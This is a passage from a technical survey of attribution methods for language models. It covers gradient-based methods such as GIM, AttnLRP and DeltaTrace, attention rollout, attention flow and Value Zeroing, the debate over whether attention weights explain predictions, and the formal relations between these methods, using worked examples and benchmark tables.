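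Edin and colleagues identified a version of the two-copy problem inside attention. Suppose a head attends equally to "1932" in sentences A and B, and both positions carry the same information. If the raw attention score of one copy falls, the softmax gives its share to the other, and the head's output hardly changes. They call this attention self-repair. If sⱼ is the attention weight on token j, and gⱼ is the rate at which the output changes with that weight, the gradient for the raw score of token j is

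sⱼ × Σ over k of sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

The two copies have the same g, so their terms cancel. With raw scores of 4, 4 and 0 for A, B and an irrelevant token, and g values of 1, 1 and 0, the gradient with respect to A's score is only 0.0045. The copies can still get credit through the vectors the head reads from them, but the part of the attribution that explains why the head attended to them almost vanishes.

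The GIM method divides the raw scores by 2 before recomputing the softmax in the backward pass. This flattens the weights, so the formula gives 0.030 for A. GIM also halves gradients at multiplications and treats the divisors in normalisation layers as constants, much as AttnLRP does. It scores each token by multiplying the modified gradient by the difference between the token's embedding and that of a blank space.

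Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they checked. The average ranged from 65 to 1,200 instances per input, depending on the model and dataset. They then compared attribution methods on seven models and six classification and question-answering datasets. The table gives results for three of the models on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. Each number is the average share of the output lost as blanks replace the highest-scoring tokens one by one, so higher is better.

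| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| AttnLRP | not available | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GIM | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The older methods are erratic. Integrated gradients was the best method on the Gemma model but scored 0.03 or less on five of the six datasets with the small Qwen model. Gradient times input scored at most 0.08 on five of the six datasets with Gemma-2 9B. *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried for steering language models, but these results suggest that it isn't reliable on every model.

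AttnLRP and GIM were much steadier. Both ran on 30 combinations of model and dataset. GIM scored higher on 17 and AttnLRP on 9, often by small margins, and they tied on the rest. GIM's correction for self-repair seems to contribute little of its advantage over the older methods. When Edin and colleagues removed the correction, scores fell in 17 of 30 cases but rose in 9. Removing the halving at multiplications lowered the score in all 30, in one case from 0.59 to 0.09.

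They also point out that the correction isn't always appropriate. It approximates the effect of changing several attention scores together, which is useful for predicting what would happen if both copies were removed. The small uncorrected gradient may be more accurate for predicting the effect of deleting only sentence A.

### Explaining generated text

For a fixed answer of many tokens, one backward pass from the summed log-probability gives the gradient for the whole answer, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Attributing each output token separately requires a separate backward pass per token. Sundararajan and colleagues computed scores for each output token in an English-to-German translation system and found, for example, that the German "und" was mostly due to the English "and".

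Unlike signed scores, gradient norms for separate output tokens can't be added to get a score for the whole answer. If a prompt token strongly supports one word of the answer and equally opposes another, its two gradients may cancel when summed, leaving a norm near zero even though each gradient has a large norm.

Adding up these scores also leaves out indirect effects. Suppose a prompt sentence leads the model to write an intermediate result, which then determines its final answer. The gradient of the final answer treats the intermediate result as fixed input, so the prompt sentence may get a low score. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* therefore computes scores for both the prompt and the earlier output at each step, then traces influence back to the prompt along every path.

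### Why this word and not that one

A next-token prediction combines several decisions, including grammatical and semantic ones. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last token before the prediction, here the function word "from". This is reasonable because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the verb is "barking".

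Their contrastive version explains the difference between the target word and an alternative, called the foil:

score of i = (gradient of [output for target − output for foil]) · (embedding of i)

Suppose "from" scores 2.0 for "barking" and 1.9 for "crying", while "dog" scores 0.8 and 0.1. Subtracting the "crying" scores from the "barking" scores cancels the support common to both verbs, leaving contrastive scores of 0.1 for "from" and 0.7 for "dog". In Yin and Neubig's example, "dog" explains why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", and "stop" explains why it preferred "barking" to "walking".

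The contrast also removes one of the choices that affected Nguyen's rankings, whether to attribute logits or log-probabilities. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits, so both targets give the same scores.

Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo with 12 types of grammatical contrast, such as "themselves" against "herself" after "Many teenagers were helping". Grammar determines which word should matter in each case, here "teenagers". Contrastive scores generally matched this word better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. For most methods, the improvement was larger when the word was further from the prediction. The test assumes that the models follow the same grammatical cues as people, which is likely for simple agreement but not certain.

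Chat models have a similar problem with formatting tokens, which received a large share of the attribution in Nguyen's 2026 tests. Like "from", these tokens may be necessary for the output but have little to do with its content. A foil should cancel part of this effect, but the user has to choose one, and a long answer has no obvious alternative.

### Long answers and reasoning

A method that works well on a single prediction may not work well on a long response. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributed whole responses from Qwen3-8B, including its reasoning. The table shows three of the paper's 13 tasks. Two involve combining facts from several sources, and the third consists of mathematical problems. The scores are from a deletion test, and lower is better.

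| Method | HotpotQA | MoreHopQA | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context length probing | 0.101 | 0.249 | 0.362 |
| ReAGent | 0.145 | 0.265 | 0.388 |
| AttnLRP | 0.155 | 0.286 | 0.368 |
| FlashTrace | 0.033 | 0.128 | 0.349 |
| DeltaTrace | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.232 |

AttnLRP was the worst of seven methods on four of the 13 tasks. On two of those tasks, HotpotQA and MoreHopQA, both black-box methods in the table did better, and FlashTrace, an earlier method designed for multi-token responses, did far better.

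DeltaTrace extends the idea behind DeepLIFT to current language models. It scores the same response twice, once with the original prompt and once with an end-of-text token in place of every token to be explained. It then works backwards using the actual changes between the two runs. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3. Their product rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a change of 1.6. Using the gradients at the final point would give 0.6 × 2 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.4. DeltaTrace uses the averages of the two runs, which gives 0.4 × 2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.6.

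Every operation has a similar rule, so the final scores add up to the measured change in the log-probability of the response. The scores are signed, and users can add them up to score a sentence or a passage. DeltaTrace had the lowest deletion score on 10 of the 13 tasks, and FlashTrace on the other three. A deletion test favours a method built to explain the effect of masking, and a prompt full of end-of-text tokens is out of distribution. But the size of the gap on MATH and MoreHopQA suggests that using finite changes instead of local slopes helps with long responses.

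### Cost and access

All of these methods need access to the model's weights. They also need more memory than a forward pass alone, because the backward pass uses intermediate results from every layer. For a model with 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, storing one vector per token per layer for a 10,000-token prompt takes about 3 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A backward pass normally needs several vectors per token per layer.

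Software can save memory by storing only some of the intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputing the rest. Achtibat and colleagues state that LRP then takes two forward passes and one backward pass. They report that memory grows with the square root of the number of layers in their table, but logarithmically in their text. DeltaTrace recomputes one layer at a time and processes attention in small blocks, so its extra memory grows linearly with text length, although the computation in attention still grows with the square of the length.

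| Method | Forward runs | Backward passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
| AttnLRP, GIM | 1, or 2 to save memory | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, DeltaTrace | 2, plus any recomputation | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300, sometimes 1,000 | the same number |

None of these numbers depends on the number of tokens in the prompt, although each run takes longer on a longer prompt. But leave-one-out needs 10,001 forward runs to score 10,000 tokens separately. Gradient methods have less of an advantage when the units being scored are larger. For a document with 100 sentences, scoring each sentence with leave-one-out takes fewer forward runs than integrated gradients with 300 steps, and it measures the effect of each deletion directly.

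## Attention-based attribution

Attention weights describe only one step of a long computation, but they already look like an attribution. Each head gives the tokens positive weights that sum to 1, so a user can colour the words of a prompt by weight and treat the result as an explanation. The model calculates these weights whenever it reads a prompt, so they need no extra pass, whereas gradient methods need a backward pass.

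To update the vector of token i, a head uses its attention weights a(i, j) to add up vectors from the tokens up to i:

output for i = Σ over j ≤ i of a(i, j) × f(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is token j's vector in that layer, f is a transformation the head learned in training, and f(xⱼ) is the token's value vector. The model adds the outputs of all the heads to token i's existing vector through the residual connection.

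### Reducing many weights to one score

A causal model predicts the next token from the vector of the last token, so an attribution normally starts from the attention weights that the heads use to update that vector. The smallest Llama 3.2 model has 16 layers with 32 heads each, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), so each prompt token has 512 such weights.

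The simplest ways to get one score are to average the weights, take the largest, or use only the last layer. Suppose three heads assign weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.8 to "1932" in sentence A of the bridge prompt, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 to the copy in sentence B. B has the higher average (0.37 against 0.30), but A has the higher maximum (0.8 against 0.5). Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, point out that the average and the maximum can produce very different explanations. Neither accounts for whether a head influences the prediction.

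Using only the last layer creates a different problem because the vectors there no longer represent single words. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer Transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural after text such as "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and compared the effect on the prediction with the attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, where each position still holds only its own word. It was slightly negative in the third and fourth layers and 0.29 in the last.

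### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout traces the weights back through the layers to the input. It assumes that a token's new vector is half its old vector and half what attention brought in, so it averages each layer's attention matrix W with the identity matrix:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

It then multiplies these matrices together, after averaging W over the heads.

Take a model with two tokens and two layers. The first token can attend only to itself. The second token gives the first a weight of 0.6 in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 2, and gives itself the rest. Averaging with the identity matrix halves the weights on the first token:

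- Layer 1: [[1, 0], [0.3, 0.7]]
- Layer 2: [[1, 0], [0.1, 0.9]]

The second row of each matrix describes how the second token's vector is made up. In layer 2, a share of 0.1 comes from the first position, which contains only the first token. The other 0.9 comes from the second position, and layer 1 has already given 0.3 of that to the first token. The final shares are therefore:

- first token: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37
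- second token: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes this calculation as a sum over paths. The first token has two paths to the output, which contribute 0.1 and 0.27.

The equal split between old and new information is only an assumption. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) found that the share coming from other tokens was considerably less than half in BERT-like models. If attention supplied 20% of each new vector in the example, the first token's share would fall from 0.37 to 0.16. Without a residual connection, it would be 0.68.

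Rollout has a further problem in causal models. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If every layer had the layer 2 matrix above, the second token would keep 0.9 of its share at each layer and pass the rest to the first token. After 32 layers, the second token would have 3% left and the first token would have 97%. Abnar and Zuidema tested a model without causal masking and warned that their methods would favour early tokens in causal models. They recommend first correcting for how much text each position can attend to.

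Their other method, attention flow, treats the same matrices as a network of pipes, with each weight as a pipe's capacity. A token's score is the maximum flow between it and the output. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so attention flow uses the minimum weight along a path, where rollout uses the product of the weights. In the example, the first token has one path that can carry 0.1 and another that can carry 0.3, for a score of 0.4. The second token's only path can carry 0.7. The scores sum to 1.1 because the method computes each maximum separately.

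The same two layers give quite different scores depending on the rule:

| Rule | First token | Second token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw weights, last layer | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Raw weights, average | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Raw weights, maximum | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Rollout | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Flow | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Flow is also much slower than rollout. According to Abnar and Zuidema, its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square, so doubling the prompt length multiplies the computation by 16 instead of 4. The table below shows how well each method's last-layer scores matched two other importance measures. The sentiment model is DistilBERT.

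| Method | Verb task, word replacement | Verb task, gradients | Sentiment task, gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw weights | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Rollout and flow are clearly better than raw attention weights on the verb task. On the sentiment task, all three are nearly unrelated to the gradients. The verb-task results come from a small model that the team trained for one grammatical decision, so they are little evidence of how rollout would do on a large language model.

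### Including the value vectors

Rollout uses only the weights, but a head multiplies each weight by a value vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore scores token j by the length of a(i, j) × f(xⱼ), where a(i, j) is the weight and f(xⱼ) is the value vector. If two tokens have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and value vectors of length 0.1 and 2, their scores are 0.08 and 0.4, so the second token contributes five times as much with a quarter of the weight.

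Earlier studies had found that BERT puts large attention weights on punctuation and on the markers at the start of a text and between passages. But Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that these tokens contributed little, because their value vectors were short. The correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator markers and close to zero for ordinary tokens. BERT also had shorter value vectors for common words than for rare ones, although its attention weights hardly depended on how common a word was.

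Scoring each token by the length of its vector ignores the vector's direction. Two tokens could contribute vectors of length 0.4 that point in opposite directions and cancel completely, yet both would score 0.4. The method also stops at the attention step, before the feed-forward network.

Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), covers the whole layer by running a small ablation inside it:

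1. Set token j's value vector to zero in every head, leaving all the attention weights as they were.
2. Compute the rest of the layer for token i, including the feed-forward network.
3. Score token j by the cosine distance between token i's new vector and its original one.

Deleting the token from the layer's input would also change the attention weights, because the softmax would share out the deleted token's weight among the other tokens. Zeroing the value vector avoids this.

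The paper tested the method on BERT with sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of another. In "Jeffrey has not passed ___ museums", for example, the word "museums" requires "these" rather than "this". BERT chose correctly 96% of the time, so it must have used these cue words. Raw attention weights highlighted them less well than random scores did. Weighting attention by value vectors worked much better, and Value Zeroing scored the cue words higher than the other attention-based methods did in every layer. The raw weights may have done badly because so much of their total goes to markers and punctuation. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later used Value Zeroing to trace how several cues in a text affect the vector of one target word.

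Value Zeroing measures how much a vector changes within one layer. AtMan also intervenes on attention, but in every layer at once, and it measures the effect on the prediction. A token could get a high Value Zeroing score for a change that has little effect on later layers. Value Zeroing also needs a rule such as rollout to combine the layer scores into one score per input token, and it must recompute part of every layer once for each token.

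### Combining attention with gradients

Raw attention weights are the same for every possible next token, because the probabilities of all the tokens come from the same final vector. The weights therefore can't explain why a model preferred "fries" to "salad". Multiplying each weight by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight makes the score specific to that output. The product estimates how much the output would fall if the weight were set to zero and the other weights stayed the same.

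| Token | Weight | Gradient | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Q | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| R | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 |

P has the largest weight but the smallest effect, and R counts against the output.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) develops this idea for a full Transformer. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation to score the attention weights in each head, combines these scores with gradients and removes negative results. It then joins the layers roughly as rollout does. In the example, R would get 0, so a user would not learn that R lowered the output.

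Combining attention with gradients can work well on large models. In Achtibat and colleagues' Wikipedia test, the one method that came fairly close to AttnLRP was of this type. AT2, a method for tracing answers to their sources, instead uses ablations to learn how much weight to give each attention head.

### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers began to test attention weights as explanations in 2019, mostly on recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and update a running state. The tested models usually read the text in both directions and had a single attention layer on top, which combined the states into one vector for a classifier.

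In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both ideas on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence implies another.

The attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures. On film reviews, they had a rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts, both correlations were below 0.15. But when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the recurrent network mixes information between words before the attention layer.

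To test whether different attention weights change the prediction, Jain and Wallace first shuffled each example's weights at random, which often made little difference. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 both times. They concluded that a heatmap of the original weights would be misleading, because "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible. However, changing the weights did change the prediction when the task was to identify patients with diabetes from hospital notes, probably because a few words are decisive.

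The bridge prompt shows a weakness in this argument. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on "1932" in sentence B and almost none on the copy in A, and the two copies have identical value vectors. Moving the weight from B to A would leave the output unchanged, but the original weights would still correctly record which position the head used, which removal methods can't show. But the weights don't show which sentence mattered, since B's vectors may include information from A.

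In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding standard. They asked only whether attention weights correctly rank the importance of the inputs to the attention layer, regardless of what information those inputs already contained from other words. In classifiers that predicted question topics and review ratings, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the model's decision changed.

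Serrano and Smith tested whether removing attention weights changed a model's decision. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in their main recurrent models, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of cases. They then ranked the weights in different ways and removed them in order until the decision changed. In every model that mixed information between words, ranking by gradient required fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it required more. In models with no mixing, attention did about as well as gradients. Ranking by the product of attention and gradient was often slightly better than either. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance and a poor way to find the smallest set of inputs behind a decision.

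In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted that attention correlates poorly with other measures. They rejected Jain and Wallace's argument from alternative weights because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each example, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation among several, so finding another explanation doesn't make it false.

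"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests of whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions. One test trained models with equal weights on every word. Accuracy hardly fell on two news datasets, so the paper excluded them, reasoning that attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it. Another test retrained the same model from different random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. On the diabetes data, the weights for patients without the disease varied a lot, which makes the alternative weights that "Attention is not Explanation" found there less surprising.

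They also trained complete models to match the original predictions while using different attention. This worked, but the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they gave several sets of weights to a simple model that processes each word separately, and measured how well it classified texts. The table shows F1 scores, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, and IMDb contains whole reviews.

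| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model most on three of the four datasets and nearly tied for first on the fourth. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that attention captures something real about which words matter. That seems right for the task as a whole, but the result doesn't establish that the recurrent model's own prediction for a particular review depended on the words with the largest weights, as a faithful attribution requires.

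In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) question why anyone would use attention to find out which input words mattered to a prediction. For a developer with this goal, methods such as gradients, relevance propagation and word removal are more direct. They cover the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one point in the middle. Convenience is a weak argument for attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova still consider studying what attention heads do worthwhile, and they allow that attention could help other users with other goals.

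Their argument is a convincing criticism of raw attention, but the simplest alternatives also have serious problems in large language models. Gradient times input, for example, performs poorly on Llama 2.

Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) reviewed the literature that followed in *Is Attention Explanation?* and found that the answer depends partly on the task. They describe work by Vashishth and colleagues in which altering the attention weights did little harm when a model classified a single text, but seriously degraded its performance at translation and at judging whether one sentence implies another. Other studies found attention heads in BERT and GPT-2 that track grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. These findings help explain what the model does in general, but not why it made a particular prediction.

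Bibal and colleagues also report that Neely and colleagues found only slight agreement among LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and other methods. If these methods don't agree with each other, attention's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence against attention. This undermines Jain and Wallace's first test, although in their data, gradients and leave-one-out agreed more with each other than either did with attention.

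Pruthi and colleagues trained models, including BERT, on gender-biased data and penalised attention to words such as pronouns. The models still relied on those words, but the words no longer stood out in the attention maps, so users thought the models were unbiased. A developer could therefore use attention maps to hide what a model relies on.

In reply to Bastings and Filippova, Bibal and colleagues argue that models learn attention anyway, so it would be useful if attention could also serve as an explanation. They see promise in training attention to match human judgements and in isolating the part of attention that affects the output. Matching human judgements makes an explanation more plausible but not, by itself, more faithful.

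Only one of the experimental works in their overview studied a GPT model. Serrano and Smith also warned that multi-head attention and self-attention, which Transformers use, might behave differently. The 2019 results therefore can't settle the question for causal language models, but they do suggest that attention becomes harder to interpret as a network mixes more information between words. A large Transformer does this in dozens of layers.

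### Problems in current language models

Attention weights, like gradient norms, are never negative, so they can't show whether a token raised or lowered the output. The word scored as most important can also differ between attention and other methods. In a film review that Lopardo and colleagues use as an example, "popular" scored highest under both the average and the maximum of the attention weights, but not under any of five methods based on gradients or LIME.

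Many heads also put most of their weight on the first token of the prompt, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token can absorb it because every later token can attend to it, and its value vector is usually short, so it adds little to the head's output. Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar pattern for BERT's separator markers. A heatmap of raw weights may therefore show very little besides a bright first token.

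Leaving out the first token and rescaling the remaining weights can introduce another error. Suppose one head gives weights of 0.98 to the first token, 0.018 to sentence A and 0.002 to sentence B, and a second head gives 0.1 to A and 0.9 to B. Rescaling each head separately turns the first head's weights into 0.9 and 0.1, and averaging the heads then gives A and B 0.5 each. The first head now counts as much as the second, although it put only 0.02 of its weight on the two sentences. Averaging first and rescaling afterwards gives 0.12 and 0.88, which better summarizes how the heads weighted the sentences.

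Later parts of the model can also cancel what a head contributed. Lopardo and colleagues prove this for a model with one attention layer. If the final layer maps a token's value vector to zero, the token has no influence through that vector, however large its attention weight. LIME and gradient times input account for the final layer, and Lopardo and colleagues also derive formulas that relate both methods to attention. In a deeper model, a later head or feed-forward network can remove information that an earlier head added, and neither raw attention nor rollout would show it.

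### Getting the weights

Even with white-box access, the attention weights may not be available by default. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention compute attention in small blocks and never store the full matrix, because moving it in and out of memory is slow. To get the weights, a user has to switch to slower code or recompute them from the vectors qᵢ and kⱼ that each head compares.

The memory needed depends on the method. For a 10,000-token prompt, each head produces an attention matrix with 100 million entries. The smallest Llama 3.2 model has 512 heads, so storing all the matrices at two bytes per entry would take about 100 gigabytes. Averaging over the heads in each layer, as rollout does, reduces this to about 3 gigabytes. Raw attention from the last token alone needs about 10 megabytes.

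Some newer models don't compute softmax weights in every layer. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, for example, three of every four layers use a form of linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text. We can calculate how much each earlier token contributed to that summary, but unlike softmax weights, these contributions can be negative and don't sum to 1. Rollout doesn't apply to them without new assumptions, whereas removing text from the prompt works the same way as in softmax models.

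## Mathematical relations between the methods and their proved limits

A short formula connects attention weights, gradients and removal scores in a small enough model, but not in one with dozens of layers. Lopardo and colleagues analyse a film-review classifier with one attention layer, several heads and a linear final layer, and express the gradient and LIME's scores in terms of the model's parameters.

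### One attention layer, three explanations

For a single head, the classifier's output is

F = Σ over t of aₜ (w · uₜ)

Here aₜ is the attention weight on token t, uₜ is its value vector, and w is the final layer, a vector that turns the head's output into one number. A positive F means a positive review. Two learned matrices, V and K, turn each token's embedding eₜ into the value vector uₜ = V eₜ and the key vector kₜ = K eₜ. The weight aₜ is the softmax of q · kₜ / √d, where q is the query vector of a marker at the start of the text and d is the length of q.

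| Explanation | What it gives for token t |
| --- | --- |
| Attention | aₜ |
| Gradient | aₜ Vᵀw + aₜ (w · uₜ − F) Kᵀq / √d |
| LIME, approximately | w · (aₜuₜ − a′ₜu′ₜ) |

The gradient is a vector of the same length as the embedding (ᵀ marks a transposed matrix). Its first term is the embedding's effect on the value vector with the attention weights fixed, and its second is the embedding's effect on those weights. Giving token t more weight takes weight from the other tokens, so it raises the output only if w · uₜ is above the current average, F. In the LIME row, a′ₜ and u′ₜ are the weight and value vector that an "unknown" token would have in the same position, because LIME replaces removed words with that token.

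The gradient formula is exact for this model. The LIME formula is an approximation, and the published version has an extra factor of 3/2 that appears to be an error. In the limit that the theorem describes, the classifier responds almost linearly to word removals, so a linear fit should approximately recover its coefficients without the extra factor. The factor seems to come from the proof's assumption that, among samples that keep a given word, every number of removed words is equally likely. Those samples actually tend to remove fewer words. The factor is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect rankings.

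Suppose token P has an attention weight of 0.6 but w · u = 0, so its value vector adds nothing to the output. The other tokens share the remaining 0.4 and each have w · u = 1, so F is 0.4.

- Attention gives P a score of 0.6.
- The LIME formula gives P only the difference from the replacement token. That is 0 if the "unknown" token would also add nothing, and −0.05 if it would add 0.05.
- The gradient usually isn't zero. Its first term is 0.6 Vᵀw, and its second is −0.24 Kᵀq / √d. Gradient times input cancels the first term and multiplies −0.24 by P's raw attention score. If that score is 1.79, the result is −0.43.

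The negative score makes sense because P draws attention away from tokens that raise the output. P's raw score of 1.79 has an exponential of 6, so the other tokens' exponentials add up to 4. If P is replaced with a token that has an exponential of 1 and adds nothing itself, the other tokens' share of attention rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the output F rises by the same amount. The LIME formula nevertheless gives P a score of 0.

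The formula misses this effect because P violates the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the exponentials lie between two fixed bounds, so each weight is roughly one divided by the length of the model's window, and replacing one token hardly changes the other tokens' weights. It also assumes a long document in a much longer window padded with "unknown" tokens, no repeated words, a large number of LIME samples and a wide kernel.

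Lopardo and colleagues compared the formula with real LIME scores on their test reviews, which do contain repeated words. The average distance between the two score vectors was 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.219. They consider the match good but don't report the magnitude of the LIME score vectors, so the relative error is unclear.

The classifier also has no residual connections or non-linear feed-forward step. Lopardo and colleagues expect residual connections to be easy to add to the analysis, but errors could build up over several layers. They also trained a six-layer classifier. In one review, the sizes of the LIME scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the average attention weights in the first layer, but one review is very little evidence about deep models.

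### Linear fits to different sets of inputs

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight attribution methods all fit a linear model to the original one. They differ in which altered inputs the fit covers, and in whether it matches the model's outputs or its slopes. Six of the eight are:

| Method | Altered inputs | What the fit matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
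| LIME | random deletions, weighted by closeness | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | random deletions, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Leave-one-out | changes to one unit at a time | outputs |
| Gradient | the input plus vanishingly small noise | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | the input plus Gaussian noise | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | the input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | slopes |

They also prove that no linear explanation of a non-linear model is accurate everywhere. If an explanation fits well on one set of inputs, there is another set where its error is at least d, the smallest worst-case error any linear model can achieve. For the bridge prompt, d is 0.2, which is the equal-weight fit's error on all four probabilities. Leave-one-out amounts to predicting 0.9 for every prompt. This is exact unless both copies are removed, in which case the error is 0.8. Which method is best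 therefore depends on which edits to the prompt matter.

A black-box method and a gradient method can agree exactly if they sample the same inputs. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves this for SmoothGrad and a continuous version of LIME that adds noise to the input instead of deleting words. For example, the plain gradient of x³ at x = 1 is 3. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the average gradient (SmoothGrad) is 3.75, and so is the slope of a straight line fitted to the function's values at the same noisy points (LIME).

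The proof requires continuous inputs, the same Gaussian noise for both methods, and a linear fit with no proximity weights and no penalty on large coefficients. Under these conditions, SmoothGrad and continuous LIME agree on average, or in the limit of many samples. The result doesn't apply to ordinary LIME for text, which deletes whole words. Continuous LIME on embeddings would also take a lot of computation. SmoothGrad has no minimum number of samples, but a linear fit without a penalty needs at least as many samples as coefficients, which is about 410,000 for a 100-token prompt with 4,096 numbers per embedding.

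Integrated gradients is a continuous form of the Shapley value. Suppose we cut every unit into many tiny pieces and add the pieces, instead of whole units, in random order. In almost every order, all the units grow at about the same pace, so when 30% of the pieces have been added, about 30% of each unit is present. The pieces therefore trace the straight path from the baseline to the input, and the gains from each unit's pieces add up to its integrated gradients value. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed this version of the Shapley value in 1974.

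The construction explains why the two methods disagree about min(x, y) at x = 1 and y = 3. On the straight path, y is three times x, so only the pieces of x raise the minimum, and x gets all the credit. When each variable is added as a whole unit, the minimum rises only when the second one is added. Each variable is second in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit.

Sarpong and Commey list further links, including one between the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient times input. The two give the same results in networks built only from weighted sums and max(0, x), with no added constants. Transformers also contain softmax and normalisation, which helps explain why AttnLRP and gradient times input gave such different results on Llama 2.

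### Attention scores and Shapley values

Attention scores that are Shapley values inherit guarantees such as a score of 0 for any token that never affects the payoff. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argue in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that raw attention weights, attention rollout and leave-one-out scores are not Shapley values for any payoff, except in degenerate cases. They argue that attention flows are Shapley values when the tokens all come from the same layer and the payoff is the total flow.

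The negative claim is too strong if taken literally. Any list of scores is the Shapley value of a game in which a set's payoff is the sum of its members' scores, because each member then adds its own score in every order. Leave-one-out scores also equal Shapley values whenever the units contribute independently. A Shapley value is useful when the payoff is something the user wants to explain, such as the probability of "1932".

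In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) identified a gap in the positive claim. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assumed that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged, but tokens may have to share limited capacity in later layers. Suppose A and B can each send 0.5 to a later position that can pass on only 0.5 in total. The total flow is 0.5 with either token alone or with both, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. But a single maximum-flow calculation may route all 0.5 through A and none through B.

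Metzger and colleagues instead compute a separate maximum flow for each token and define the payoff as the sum of these flows. They acknowledge that the scores are then trivially Shapley values. A and B would each get 0.5, for a total of twice what the network can carry. In both versions the payoff is an amount of attention flow, so the Shapley guarantees don't extend to the model's prediction.

### Transformers and additive functions

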